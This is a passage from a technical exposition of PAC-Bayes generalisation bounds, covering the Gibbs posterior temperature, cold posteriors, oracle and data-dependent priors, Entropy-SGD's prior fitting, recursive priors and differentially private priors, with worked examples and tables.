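Their worst-case problem shows why the λ = 1 rule is too cold. One predictor with a substantial prior probability has an error of 0.10. Each predictor in an endless list of others has a higher error e, and their mistakes are independent. Describing the labels with the good predictor means recording its mistakes, which takes 0.469 bits per example. A bad predictor fits all n examples by luck with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, so roughly the first (1 − e)^(−n) predictors on the list will probably include one that does. The prior falls roughly as one over the position in the list, so identifying this predictor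 takes about log₂[1/(1 − e)] bits per example. For e below 0.28 this is less than 0.469, and the λ = 1 rule chooses the lucky predictor however large the sample.

A larger λ increases the penalty for the position in the list. The next table is calculated from Zhu and colleagues' formulas, with the good predictor's error set to 0.10.

| λ | β at a training error of 0.10 | Worst-case error for large samples |
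|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.4n | 0.48 |
| 1 | 2.2n | 0.28 |
| 2 | 1.1n | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.44n | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.22n | 0.11 |
| Proportional to √n | Proportional to √n | 0.10 |

The error reaches 0.10 whenever λ grows without limit but more slowly than n/log n. If λ grows faster than n, the posterior stays close to the prior and underfits.

Averaging over a prior on the noise level does not solve the problem. Zhu and colleagues prove that the full Bayesian posterior has the same worst-case lower limit of 0.28 for any fixed prior of this kind. The prior would have to change with the sample size to reproduce a larger λ. The Bayesian choice still does well when the labels are nearly noise-free. If the good predictor makes no mistakes, the worst-case error at λ = 1 tends to zero.

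### Cold posteriors

Bayesian neural networks have often done better in experiments when β is far above n. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) raised the whole Bayes posterior to the power 1/T, where T is a temperature. With cross-entropy loss this gives β = n/T. A posterior with T below 1 is called cold. Lowering T also sharpens the prior, since a Gaussian prior's variance is multiplied by T.

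For a ResNet-20 image classifier on CIFAR-10, accuracy and cross-entropy improved markedly once T was below 0.1 (β above 10n), and the improvement persisted down to T = 0.0001. For a text classifier on IMDB film reviews, the best range for T was roughly 0.01 to 0.2 (β between 5n and 100n). At T = 1, both models predicted worse than networks trained with SGD. On synthetic data generated from the prior, however, T = 1 was best, as Bayesian theory predicts.

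Wenzel and colleagues average the predictions of many sampled networks, whereas a PAC-Bayes bound covers the average error of individual draws. If three networks each misclassify a different 10% of inputs in a two-class task, a random draw errs on 10% of inputs, but a majority vote makes no errors. Averaging can therefore tolerate more noise in the weights than a randomised predictor can.

Several explanations for the cold posterior effect have some experimental support. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) attributes it mainly to data augmentation (training on altered copies of each image), which does not fit simply into a Bayesian likelihood. Without augmentation, the effect disappeared, and networks sampled at T = 1 outperformed SGD and ensembles of separately trained networks.

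*A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (2020) points instead to how people select the data. Image collections tend to keep only images whose labels are clear. If three independent labellers must agree before an image is included, the probability that they all choose a given label is the cube of the probability that one does. This cubes the likelihood, which corresponds to β = 3n. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10's labels removed the cold posterior effect and, at higher noise levels, reversed it. This agrees with Zhu and colleagues' theory, in which β can be larger for clean labels than for noisy ones.

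Approximate sampling can produce the effect even if the model is right. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) studies posteriors that treat every weight as an independent Gaussian. Suppose a prediction depends on θ₁ + θ₂, and the data constrain the sum tightly but each weight only loosely. Let the exact posterior have a precision matrix (the inverse of its covariance) with 100 on the diagonal and 99 off it. The sum then has variance 0.010 and each weight has variance 0.50. The best independent approximation gives each weight a variance of 0.01, but because it ignores their negative correlation, the sum has variance 0.020. Setting T to about 0.5 halves that variance and restores the correct spread of predictions.

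*Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) compares seven approximation methods and four families of prior on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, without augmentation and with T from 1 to 10⁻⁷. Independent-Gaussian methods showed a pronounced cold posterior effect, while methods that train several interacting networks showed little. The choice among Gaussian, Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t priors hardly mattered. Because the effect appeared without augmentation, augmentation cannot be its only cause. The difference between methods suggests that a good result at low temperature may be evidence about the approximation more than about the exact Gibbs posterior.

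In PAC-Bayes theory β is a free parameter, so there is no reason to expect its best value to be n. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) computed a bound as a function of temperature, using Gaussian approximations around trained networks, and the bound closely tracked the test log-loss. A bound that does this must depend on the data. For ten classes with an initial cross-entropy of log 10, Harel and colleagues' formula at β = 10n allows a gap of 3.4 between training and test error rates, although neither rate can exceed 1.

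## What is the best prior, and what goes wrong if it is fitted to the training data?

A PAC-Bayes bound is valid for any prior chosen before the sample arrives. For a given learning rule, the prior that makes the bound smallest is the posterior averaged over all the datasets the source could have produced. Computing this average requires knowing the source. Fitting the prior to the one available sample instead can shrink the penalty to zero, but then the guarantee no longer holds.

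### The posterior averaged over datasets

A learning rule turns each sample S into a posterior ρ_S. Let ρ̄ be the average of these posteriors over samples. For any prior π chosen without the sample,

average of KL(ρ_S‖π) = average of KL(ρ_S‖ρ̄) + KL(ρ̄‖π)

where both averages are over samples. This follows from splitting log(ρ_S/π) into log(ρ_S/ρ̄) + log(ρ̄/π). Only the last term depends on π, and it is zero when π = ρ̄. Nothing else in the linear bound involves the prior, so ρ̄ also minimises the expected value of that bound. John Langford and Avrim Blum first studied this optimisation in 2003, and Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Data in PAC-Bayes Bounds*, call ρ̄ the oracle prior. For the square-root bound, it minimises only an upper limit on the expected value.

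With the oracle prior, the average divergence equals the mutual information I(θ;S) between the weights and the sample. No prior chosen without the sample gives a smaller average. Mutual information is the KL divergence of the joint distribution of θ and S from the distribution they would have if they were independent, so it is zero when the weights do not depend on the sample.

Suppose we estimate the mean of a 10-dimensional Gaussian from 100 examples, with squared distance as the loss. Each coordinate has variance 1 and a true mean of 1, and the initial prior is a standard Gaussian centred at zero. At β = 50, the Gibbs posterior has variance 0.0099 in each coordinate, and its average divergence from this prior is 23.1 nats. The oracle prior, which has mean 0.99 and variance 0.0197 in each coordinate, reduces the average divergence to 3.4 nats, but setting its centre requires knowing the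 true mean.

For a neural network, the oracle prior is even harder to obtain. Dziugaite and colleagues know of no usable description of the distribution of SGD's weights over datasets, even when the source is known. The oracle prior also doesn't guarantee a useful bound. Dziugaite and colleagues construct a linear classification problem with 100 examples in which early examples strongly influence the weights, and the expected linear bound exceeds 1 even with the oracle prior. More generally, Roi Livni and Shay Moran proved in 2020 that for some model classes of finite capacity, every learning rule has a data source on which PAC-Bayes bounds are trivial, even if the prior can depend on that source.

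### An exact formula for the Gibbs posterior's gap

For the Gibbs posterior, information determines the generalisation gap exactly. Aminian, Bu and colleagues (2021), in *An Exact Characterization of the Generalization Error for the Gibbs Algorithm*, proved that

average of [L(Gibbs) − L̂(Gibbs)] = [I(θ;S) + I′(θ;S)]/β

where the average is over samples. I′ is the lautum information ("mutual" spelled backwards), which is the same KL divergence as mutual information with its two arguments exchanged.

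The proof compares the average of log Gibbs(θ) when θ comes from the posterior for the sample S with its average when θ comes from the posterior for another, independent sample. The difference between the two averages is I + I′. Since log Gibbs(θ) = log π(θ) − βL̂(θ) − log Z, and the weights and the samples each have the same distribution in both cases, the prior and Z cancel, leaving β times the difference in average training loss. In the second case the weights are independent of S, so their average loss on S is the expected loss.

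In the Gaussian example, the mutual information is 3.44 nats and the lautum information is 6.46, so the average gap is 9.90/50 = 0.198. For d dimensions, data variance v and prior variance σ², the general formula is

gap = 2dv/(n[1 + 1/(2βσ²)])

As β grows, the Gibbs posterior concentrates on the weights with the lowest training loss, and the gap approaches 2dv/n, which is 0.2 here. The gap stays finite because the information grows in proportion to β.

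The exact formula is hard to evaluate for a network, but it leads to a simple limit. For losses between 0 and 1, a standard information-theoretic result bounds the average gap by √(I/(2n)). The exact formula implies that I is at most β times the gap. Combining the two gives

average gap ≤ β/(2n)

Aminian and colleagues credit this limit to earlier work and tighten it by a factor of 1 + C when the lautum information is at least C times the mutual information. The simple limit is already fairly tight, since the idealised memoriser from the previous section has a gap of 0.025 at β = 0.1n, half the limit of 0.05.

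### A prior built from the expected loss

Guy Lever, François Laviolette and John Shawe-Taylor obtained a similar limit that holds with high probability over the sample. They replaced the training loss in the Gibbs posterior with the expected loss and used the result as the prior:

π_L(θ) ∝ π(θ)·exp(−βL(θ))

π_L is a valid prior because it depends only on the source, even though nobody can compute it. Olivier Catoni had already compared posteriors with priors of this kind in *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* (2007). The useful discovery was that one can bound the divergence from π_L without knowing π_L.

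Adding the two divergences between the Gibbs posterior and π_L cancels both partition functions:

KL(Gibbs‖π_L) + KL(π_L‖Gibbs) = β{[L(Gibbs) − L̂(Gibbs)] + [L̂(π_L) − L(π_L)]}

Let D be the first divergence, and drop the second, which is never negative. The square-root form of Maurer's bound with prior π_L limits both brackets on the right. Its divergence term is D for the Gibbs posterior and zero for π_L itself. With a = log(2√n/δ), this gives

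D ≤ β[√((D + a)/(2n)) + √(a/(2n))]

Since D = (D + a) − a is a difference of two squares, dividing by √(D + a) + √a gives √(D + a) ≤ √a + β/√(2n). Squaring,

D ≤ β√(2a/n) + β²/(2n)

Substituting this into Maurer's bound gives the theorem. Its square-root form is

L(Gibbs) ≤ L̂(Gibbs) + β/(2n) + √(a/(2n))

Dziugaite and Roy restate the theorem with the logarithm a outside the first square root, which makes the limit on D somewhat larger than the one derived here.

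For n = 60,000, β = 6,000 and δ = 0.05, the divergence is at most 405 nats and the gap is at most 0.059. Harel and colleagues bound the gap at 0.186 for the same temperature, but their result covers a Langevin run stopped at any time, while this one requires an exact sample from the Gibbs posterior.

The comparison also assumes that the loss in the exponent lies between 0 and 1. If the loss has a range of 4, as a truncated cross-entropy might, β must be multiplied by 4 in the limit on D. That limit then rises to about 5,200 nats, and the limit on the gap in classification error rises to 0.21.

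Later work refined the theorem. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* (2022) reports that Luca Oneto and colleagues proved a tighter limit on the divergence. Aminian and colleagues allow the prior to use the expected loss under any known distribution, with an extra term that grows with that distribution's divergence from the true source. For a single draw from a Gibbs distribution, Viallard and colleagues avoid computing the partition function by comparing the draw with a second set of weights drawn from the prior.

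The prior depends on the source, but the limit on D, and therefore the final penalty, depends only on β and n. Dziugaite and Roy point out that the limit is therefore loose at any temperature where some source would cause overfitting, which is the same objection as in the previous section.

### Fitting the prior to the sample

Now suppose that someone ignores the requirement and chooses both distributions to minimise

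L̂(ρ) + KL(ρ‖π)/β

on the same sample. For a fixed prior, the best posterior is the Gibbs posterior. For a fixed posterior, the best prior is the posterior itself, which makes the divergence zero. Alternating these two steps never increases the objective.

The first posterior is proportional to π(θ)·exp(−βL̂(θ)). When it becomes the prior, the next Gibbs step multiplies it by exp(−βL̂(θ)) again. After k rounds,

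ρ_k(θ) ∝ π(θ)·exp(−kβL̂(θ))

Each round therefore adds β to the inverse temperature. As k grows, the distribution concentrates on the weights with the lowest training loss in the original prior's support. The next table shows the results for the four classifiers from the earlier example, with β = 10. The divergence reported for each round is measured from the prior used in that round.

| Round | Total inverse temperature | Training error | Reported divergence (nats) | Divergence from the original prior (nats) |
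|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.126 | 0.450 | 0.450 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.110 | 0.053 | 0.658 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.102 | 0.002 | 1.021 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.100 | below 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.386 |

With only four classifiers, the reported divergence understates the divergence from the original prior by at most log 4 nats. The gap can be much larger in a flexible model such as the idealised memoriser. With 8,000 random labels and β = 1,000, the total inverse temperature after 64 rounds is 64,000 and the training error is 0.0003. The reported divergence is 0.02 nats, while the divergence from the original prior is about 5,500 nats. At δ = 0.05, the linear bound's formula gives a limit of 0.019 on the expected error, but the true error is 0.5.

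Fitting the prior to the training data breaks the premise that the prior does not depend on the sample used in the bound. Slides from an IAS (2019) workshop on deep learning theory give the order as data source, then prior, then sample. *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach* (2026), which also uses Gibbs posteriors, keeps the same condition.

Rivasplata, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds*, trace the condition to the step of the proof that bounds an exponential average. In the proof of the linear bound given earlier, this is the average of exp(β[L(θ) − L̂(θ)]) over the prior and over samples. For a fixed prior, it is at most exp(β²/(8n)), which is e^15.6 in the memoriser example. If the prior has collapsed onto weights that fit the random labels, the generalisation gap is almost 0.5, so the average is about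 e^500. The bound then fails because its formula still uses exp(β²/(8n)).

The alternation is legitimate if the prior step averages the posterior over datasets instead of copying the posterior for one dataset. This version is known in information theory as the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. For the memoriser, averaging over random labels gives back the original prior, so every round at β = 1,000 repeats the first posterior, which has a training error of 0.47 and a divergence of about 16 nats. The procedure therefore never memorises the labels.

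### Local entropy

A less extreme procedure fits only the centre of the prior. Let the prior π_w be a Gaussian centred at w, with variance 1/(βγ) for every weight, where γ > 0 is fixed. Its Gibbs posterior is

G_w(θ) ∝ exp(−βL̂(θ) − (βγ/2)·‖θ − w‖²)

The local entropy at w is the logarithm of the integral that normalises this expression:

F(w) = log ∫ exp(−βL̂(θ) − (βγ/2)·‖θ − w‖²) dθ

By the free-energy identity, the smallest value of L̂(ρ) + KL(ρ‖π_w)/β over all posteriors is −(1/β)·log Z(w), where Z(w) is the average of exp(−βL̂) under π_w. A Gaussian density has a normalising factor, and including it gives

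log Z(w) = F(w) − (d/2)·log(2π/(βγ))

where π on the right is the number 3.14159…. The last term does not depend on w. Maximising the local entropy over w is therefore exactly the same as minimising, over the centre of the prior, the bound evaluated at that prior's Gibbs posterior. Dziugaite and Roy (2018), in *Entropy-SGD optimizes the prior of a PAC-Bayes bound*, proved this result for a bounded loss and a fixed β.

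At β = n with cross-entropy loss, this amounts to choosing the prior's centre by maximising the marginal likelihood, which Bayesian statisticians call empirical Bayes.

At the bottom of a quadratic valley with minimum loss m and curvatures h₁, …, h_d, the minimised objective is

m + (1/(2β))·[log(1 + h₁/γ) + … + log(1 + h_d/γ)]

Local entropy therefore favours valleys that are deep or flat, and β sets the balance between depth and flatness. Suppose γ = 1 and the loss has two valleys in 1,000 dimensions. The sharp valley has minimum loss 0 and curvature 100 in every direction, and the flat valley has minimum loss 0.01 and curvature 1 in every direction. At β = 10,000 the objective is 0.231 for the sharp valley and 0.045 for the flat one, so minimising it selects the flat valley. At β = 2,000,000 the values are 0.0012 and 0.0102, so minimising it selects the sharp valley.

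Local entropy depends mostly on perturbations of the weights that have low training loss. The average loss under Gaussian noise counts every perturbation equally, so one very bad region can dominate it. Dziugaite and Roy's earlier MNIST bound used a Gaussian posterior and a fixed prior, whereas maximising local entropy uses the optimal posterior and moves the prior.

### How Entropy-SGD works

Chaudhari, Choromanska and colleagues (2016) introduced *Entropy-SGD*, an algorithm that increases local entropy to find wide valleys in the loss. They motivated it by measuring curvature in a small convolutional network trained on MNIST, where about 94% of the curvatures at the trained weights were close to zero.

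The gradient of the local entropy has a simple form. Only the quadratic term in the exponent depends on w, and its derivative is βγ(θ − w). Averaging under G_w gives

∇F(w) = βγ(μ_w − w), where μ_w = average of θ under G_w

The gradient therefore points from the current centre to the mean of the Gibbs posterior. Dziugaite and Roy print this formula with the opposite sign, and following it as printed would lower the local entropy.

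Computing μ_w exactly is intractable, so each update runs a short inner loop of SGLD. It starts at θ = w and repeats

θ ← θ − η′[minibatch gradient of L̂(θ) + γ(θ − w)] + √(2η′/β)·ξ

The term γ(θ − w) pulls the samples back towards the centre of the prior. A running average of the samples, in which the newest sample has a weight of 0.75, estimates μ_w. The outer loop then moves the centre:

w ← w − η(w − μ_w)

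Chaudhari and colleagues used this form but left out a factor of γ. On MNIST they ran 20 inner steps with η′ = 0.1 and started the outer step size at η = 1. They increased γ gradually during training, so the search began over a wide region and then narrowed.

With η = 1 and an accurate μ_w, the outer step is the "prior becomes posterior" step from the previous argument, restricted to Gaussians of fixed width. Among these Gaussians, the one centred at the mean of G_w has the smallest divergence from G_w. For a quadratic loss with curvature h and minimum at θ*, one round multiplies the distance w − θ* by γ/(h + γ). With γ = 0.1, the factor is 1/11 in a direction of curvature 1 and 0.99 in a direction of curvature 0.001.

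The fixed width prevents a complete collapse, so the reported divergence stays above zero, but it omits the divergence that moving the centre would add. If the prior had stayed at the starting weights, moving the posterior's mean a distance r away would add βγr²/2 nats, which is 10,000 nats when β = 20,000, γ = 1 and r = 1.

The inner loop is also too short to sample G_w accurately. With the initial MNIST settings, γ = 10⁻⁴ and β = 2,000,000, the standard deviation of G_w in a flat direction is 0.071, but 20 steps of injected noise spread the weights by only 0.0014. Chaudhari and colleagues note that the loop resembles ordinary SGD with averaging. Entropy-SGD also returns the centre w as its trained network, while the PAC-Bayes formula applies to weights drawn at random from G_w.

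Entropy-SGD reached an error of 1.37% with a fully connected network on MNIST, against 1.39% for the Adam optimiser. With a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, its error was 7.81%, against 7.71% for SGD. It trained recurrent language models in roughly half as many passes through the data as the baselines, and their predictions were slightly better. These results support Entropy-SGD as an optimiser, but they do not test the PAC-Bayes bound.

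### What happens on random labels

Dziugaite and Roy tested Entropy-SGD on the two-class MNIST task from their earlier study, using all 60,000 training images. They used a convolutional network with 126,711 parameters and two larger fully connected networks. They trained each network on the true labels and on random ones. They capped the cross-entropy at 4 and compared Entropy-SGD with SGD and with SGLD applied directly to the training loss.

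The temperature is reported as "thermal noise" √(2/β), the factor that multiplies √η′·ξ in the inner loop. Halving this noise makes β four times larger. The table lists β for each noise setting and whether the convolutional network overfitted random labels.

| Thermal noise | β | β/n | SGLD overfits random labels | Entropy-SGD overfits random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 800 | 0.013 | No | No |
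| 0.01 | 20,000 | 0.33 | Yes | No |
| 0.005 | 80,000 | 1.3 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.001 | 2,000,000 | 33 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.0001 | 200,000,000 | 3,300 | Yes | Yes |

On true labels, Entropy-SGD and SGLD both had small generalisation gaps, and Entropy-SGD had a lower training error at the same noise level. At a noise level of 0.01, Entropy-SGD performed well on true labels and did not overfit random ones. SGD had the lowest test error on true labels but overfitted random labels the most.

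At low noise, Entropy-SGD and draws from its Gibbs posterior quickly reached zero training error on random labels. Dziugaite and Roy report that the PAC-Bayes bound fails in practice when it is computed as if the prior had not been fitted to the training data.

The original code made overfitting more likely by reducing the noise. Chaudhari and colleagues defined local entropy at β = 1, which corresponds to a thermal noise of √2, but multiplied the injected noise by 0.001 on MNIST and 0.0001 on CIFAR-10. (Dziugaite and Roy give 0.0001 for MNIST.) This changes the objective as well as the sampling accuracy, because the inner loop then targets a Gibbs posterior with β in the millions. As in the two-valley example, a large β makes depth matter much more than width.

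The change also undermines the theoretical argument for the algorithm. Chaudhari and colleagues argued that local entropy is smoother than the training loss and should therefore generalise better. Their proof assumed that no curvature is close to zero, which they acknowledged was unrealistic, and did not account for the reduced noise. Dziugaite and Roy calculate that reducing the noise raises the limit on how steeply the objective can change by a factor of about 10⁶ to 10⁸, so the claim of extra smoothness no longer holds.

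At these temperatures, even a legitimate prior would not give a useful guarantee. Dziugaite and Roy's version of the linear bound requires β to be below 2n divided by the range of the loss. With 60,000 images and a range of 4, β must be below 30,000, which means the thermal noise must be above about 0.008. The setting of 0.01 meets this condition, but its prior still depends on the sample. Dziugaite and Roy's remedy, Entropy-SGLD, adds noise to the outer step as well, so the centre of the prior depends only weakly on any single example.

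## How can a prior learned from data still give a valid bound?

A prior learned from data gives a valid bound if the bound is computed on examples that weren't used to learn the prior, or if no single example could have changed the prior much. Splitting the data meets the first condition but leaves fewer examples for the bound. Differential privacy meets the second by adding noise to the prior. For neural networks, the privacy guarantee relies on an unproved assumption that the sampler has converged.

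### Splitting the sample

Ambroladze, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2006), in *Tighter PAC-Bayes Bounds*, learned a prior for support vector machines from part of the training sample and computed the bound on the rest. Suppose m of the n examples go to the prior π₁, and L̂₂ is the average loss on the other n − m. Maurer's bound then takes the form given in *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021):

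kl(L̂₂(ρ)‖L(ρ)) ≤ [KL(ρ‖π₁) + log(2√(n − m)/δ)]/(n − m)

This needs no new proof, because π₁ does not depend on the examples that remain. The posterior ρ may still use all n.

Examples used to learn the prior can't also be used to compute the bound, so the divergence is divided by a smaller number. In the earlier worked case, a divergence of 5,000 nats and 60,000 examples gave a limit of 0.154. If half the examples go to the prior and the error on the rest is still 0.03, the limit improves only if the divergence falls below about 2,500 nats.

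Dziugaite and colleagues worked out when a split prior improves on the oracle prior, which is the posterior averaged over datasets. For the linear bound, the m examples used to learn the prior must carry more than a fraction m/n of the information the weights contain about the whole sample. The excess must also be large enough to offset a small penalty for the shorter evaluation sample and any difference in average loss between the evaluation examples and the full sample. Splitting gains nothing if every example influences the weights equally. In the linear classification problem described earlier, early examples have the most influence because the step size shrinks during training. Learning the prior from the first 24 of the 100 examples lowers the expected bound from above 1 to about 0.15.

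SGD behaves similarly. Dziugaite and colleagues trained one network on all the data and another on only an initial portion. Both started from the same weights and saw the same first minibatches. The second network's weights predicted the first's final weights fairly well. Placing Gaussians around the two sets of weights gave an error bound of about 11% on MNIST, compared with 46% for the best bound previously published for such networks. The bound was looser when SGD had trained to a lower error.

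Minimising the bound directly gave tighter bounds. For a fully connected network on ten-class MNIST, a prior centred on random weights gave a test error of 0.116 and a bound of 0.303. Using 70% of the data to learn the prior reduced these to 0.022 and 0.031. For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the best test error was about 0.20 and the bound about 0.23, while ordinary training without augmentation or weight decay gave an error of about 0.16.

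### Chaining priors without discarding data

A split-prior bound ignores how much data went into the prior, so a prior learned from 100 examples gets the same treatment as one learned from 30,000. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) compares this to a leak, because each new prior loses the confidence information gathered for the previous one. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Recursive PAC-Bayes*, avoid the loss by writing the posterior's expected loss as

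L(ρ) = [L(ρ) − γL(π₁)] + γL(π₁)

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The prior π₁ depends only on the first part of the data, S₁. It is also a posterior relative to an earlier, data-free prior π₀, so Maurer's bound can limit L(π₁) using all n examples, including those in S₁. The term in brackets is an excess loss, which one bounds on the rest of the data with π₁ as the prior.

The same step can be repeated. Divide the data into T chunks and let π_t depend on chunks 1 to t. If B_t is the limit on L(π_t) and E_t the limit on the excess loss, then

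B_t = E_t + γB_{t−1}

The evaluation of E_t uses chunks t to T, so chunk t is used both to train π_t and to evaluate it. The value of γ must not depend on the examples used to evaluate E_t, but one can try several values by taking a union bound over them.

This works only if the bound on the excess loss benefits from its low variance, which Maurer's bound alone does not. With γ = ½, the excess loss on one example is −½, 0, ½ or 1, depending on which of the two predictors errs. Wu and colleagues bound separately the probabilities that it is at least 0, at least ½ and equal to 1. Each limit comes from inverting Maurer's bound with

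c = [KL(π_t‖π_{t−1}) + log(6T√n_t/δ)]/n_t

where n_t is the number of examples in chunks t to T. Half the sum of the three limits, minus ½, gives E_t.

They trained Gaussian posteriors on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which have 60,000 images each. In the eight-chunk version, the chunks grew from 469 images to 30,000. The "excess loss" row below is for an earlier method that compares the posterior with a single classifier trained on the first half of the data.

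| Prior | MNIST test error | MNIST limit | Fashion-MNIST test error | Fashion-MNIST limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No data | 0.335 | 0.457 | 0.384 | 0.464 |
| Half the data | 0.371 | 0.408 | 0.413 | 0.440 |
| Half the data, excess loss | 0.151 | 0.192 | 0.285 | 0.342 |
| Recursive, 2 chunks | 0.139 | 0.321 | 0.266 | 0.404 |
| Recursive, 8 chunks | 0.097 | 0.158 | 0.192 | 0.242 |

The first prior in the eight-chunk MNIST run had a limit of 0.612. Each step halves the amount carried over from the previous step, so the first prior's limit adds only 0.005 to the final limit.

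These results favour recursion over the other methods under one training procedure, but they do not show that it is the tightest method known. Dziugaite and colleagues' split prior gave a bound of 0.031 on MNIST, and even their data-free prior gave 0.303, well below the 0.457 in the table. Much of the difference must therefore come from the networks and their training.

### Is a split prior just a train–test split?

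García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, argue that on harder tasks such as CIFAR-10, using a learned prior "becomes equivalent to a train-test split pipeline" with extra complexity. They cite results from *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks* (Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues, 2021), where the CIFAR-10 posteriors hardly differed from their priors and predicted no better.

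Dziugaite and colleagues' CIFAR-10 result fits this objection. Their test error fell as the prior's share of the data rose to about 90%, leaving 5,000 images for the bound. If the error on those images was 0.20, Maurer's bound gives a limit of 0.23 when the divergence is about 5 nats, or at most about 15 allowing for rounding. So nearly all the learning took place before the PAC-Bayes bound was applied.

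If the posterior equals the prior, an ordinary test-set bound is also tighter than the PAC-Bayes bound, because it replaces log(2√(n − m)/δ) with log(1/δ). Learning the prior from 70% of the MNIST data leaves 18,000 images. A fixed predictor with an error of 0.022 on those images would have an error bound of 0.025, compared with the 0.031 reported by Dziugaite and colleagues. Refining the posterior on the remaining images has to lower the error enough to make up this difference.

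Dziugaite and colleagues reply that their posterior learns from the entire sample, whereas a predictor tested on held-out data must not have been trained on those data. They add that a test set can show that a predictor generalises but not why. A PAC-Bayes bound relates generalisation to stability, meaning how well part of the data predicts the weights learned from all of it. They accept that someone who only wants the tightest bound should train on most of any extra data and hold out a small part for testing.

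The reply is convincing for the SGD experiments, where the posterior is centred on weights learned from all the data and the divergence measures how predictable those weights are. It is much weaker when the divergence is only a few nats, because the bound then assumes a good prior without explaining how training on the first 90% of the data produced it.

Recursive priors partly answer the objection, because their bound also covers the early stages of learning. Even so, in the eight-chunk MNIST run, the last chunk contained half the data but lowered the test error only from 0.099 to 0.097, with a divergence of about 18 nats. Leaving data out of the prior altogether loosens the bound. On CIFAR-10, the tightest bound that García-Pérez and colleagues obtained this way was 0.738.

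### Priors that barely depend on any one example

Some methods use the whole sample for both the prior and the bound. *PAC-Bayes Bounds with Data Dependent Priors* (Parrado-Hernández, Ambroladze and colleagues, 2012) studies an "expectation prior" for support vector machines that needs no separate dataset. Alquier describes a technique of Catoni's that uses a Gibbs distribution built from the training loss as the prior, but knew of no application to neural networks.

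Differential privacy is a more general approach. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues developed it to protect individuals whose records are in a database. A randomised algorithm is ε-differentially private if, for any two samples S and S* that differ in one example and any set B of possible outputs,

P[output on S is in B] ≤ e^ε · P[output on S* is in B]

At ε = 0.1, replacing one example can raise the probability of any outcome by at most about 10.5%. Further processing that does not use the data again cannot weaken this guarantee, so if a weight vector w is private, a Gaussian prior centred on it is private too.

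Max-information connects privacy to the PAC-Bayes bound by measuring how far the prior is from being independent of the sample. Let S′ be a fresh sample, drawn independently of w. The max-information with slack b is the smallest k such that, for every event E,

P[(S, w) is in E] ≤ e^k · P[(S′, w) is in E] + b

Replacing the examples one at a time shows that k is at most nε, even with no slack. Dwork and colleagues proved that a small slack gives a much better limit:

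k ≤ nε²/2 + ε√(n·log(2/b)/2)

The limit on k can be lowered because the effects of different examples partly cancel. For 60,000 examples, ε = 0.0327 and b = 0.025, it falls from 1,962 to 44 nats.

Dziugaite and Roy use this result to correct Maurer's bound. For any fixed prior, the bound at confidence level 1 − δ′ fails on a set of samples with probability at most δ′. If the prior depends on w, and w comes from the same sample, the probability of failure is at most e^k·δ′ + b. Setting b = δ/2 and δ′ = e^(−k)·δ/2 makes this total δ. The smaller δ′ adds k nats to the bound, so with probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior ρ satisfies

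kl(L̂(ρ)‖L(ρ)) ≤ [KL(ρ‖π_w) + log(4√n/δ)]/n + ε²/2 + ε√(log(4/δ)/(2n))

The loss must lie between 0 and 1. Both L̂(ρ) and the denominator n refer to the full sample, including the examples that influenced the prior. The last two terms loosen the bound to account for learning the prior from those examples.

### A single Gibbs draw is private

Sampling from a Gibbs posterior adds the required noise automatically. Suppose the loss in the exponent has a range of width Δ. As in the earlier stability argument, replacing one example changes exp(−βL̂(θ)) by a factor of at most exp(βΔ/n). The partition function Z changes by at most the same factor, so one draw is private with

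ε = 2βΔ/n

This is an instance of the exponential mechanism, which Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar introduced in 2007. The guarantee covers one draw, and two independent draws double ε. The Gibbs posterior itself can't serve as a private prior under this guarantee, because its full density is an exact function of the sample.

The table shows how quickly the penalty grows for n = 60,000, δ = 0.05 and a cross-entropy loss restricted to a range of 4. The last column gives the bound on the expected error in the best case, when the training error and the divergence from the prior are both zero.

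| ε | β of the draw | Penalty (nats) | Best possible limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0327 | 245 | 44 | 0.0009 |
| 0.1 | 750 | 336 | 0.006 |
| 0.5 | 3,750 | 7,681 | 0.120 |
| 1 | 7,500 | 30,363 | 0.397 |

The prior must therefore come from a noisy draw, but the posterior can be much colder. Dziugaite and Roy tried this on ten-class MNIST with 50,000 training images. They ran SGLD at β = 1,000, centred a Gaussian prior on the result, and then continued at a larger β to obtain the posterior. The first stage has ε = 0.16, which adds about 0.014 to the right-hand side of the bound. The table compares the resulting limits with those from the theorem of Lever and colleagues, which uses the expected-loss prior.

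| β of the posterior | Test error | Limit, private prior | Limit, Lever and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| 30,000 | 0.07 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 0.06 | 0.65 | 1 |

The bound with the private prior remains informative at lower temperatures because it uses the actual divergence, which is smaller on easy data. At β = 300,000, this bound also reaches 1. It is loose partly because Z is estimated from 100,000 draws from the prior. So few of these draws have a very low loss that the estimate usually makes the divergence too large.

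### When the sampler is only close to private

SGLD samples only approximately from the Gibbs posterior, and closeness in Wasserstein distance does not make its output ε-differentially private. Differential privacy limits the probability ratio for every set of outputs, however small. But two distributions can be very close in Wasserstein distance and still give some sets completely different probabilities.

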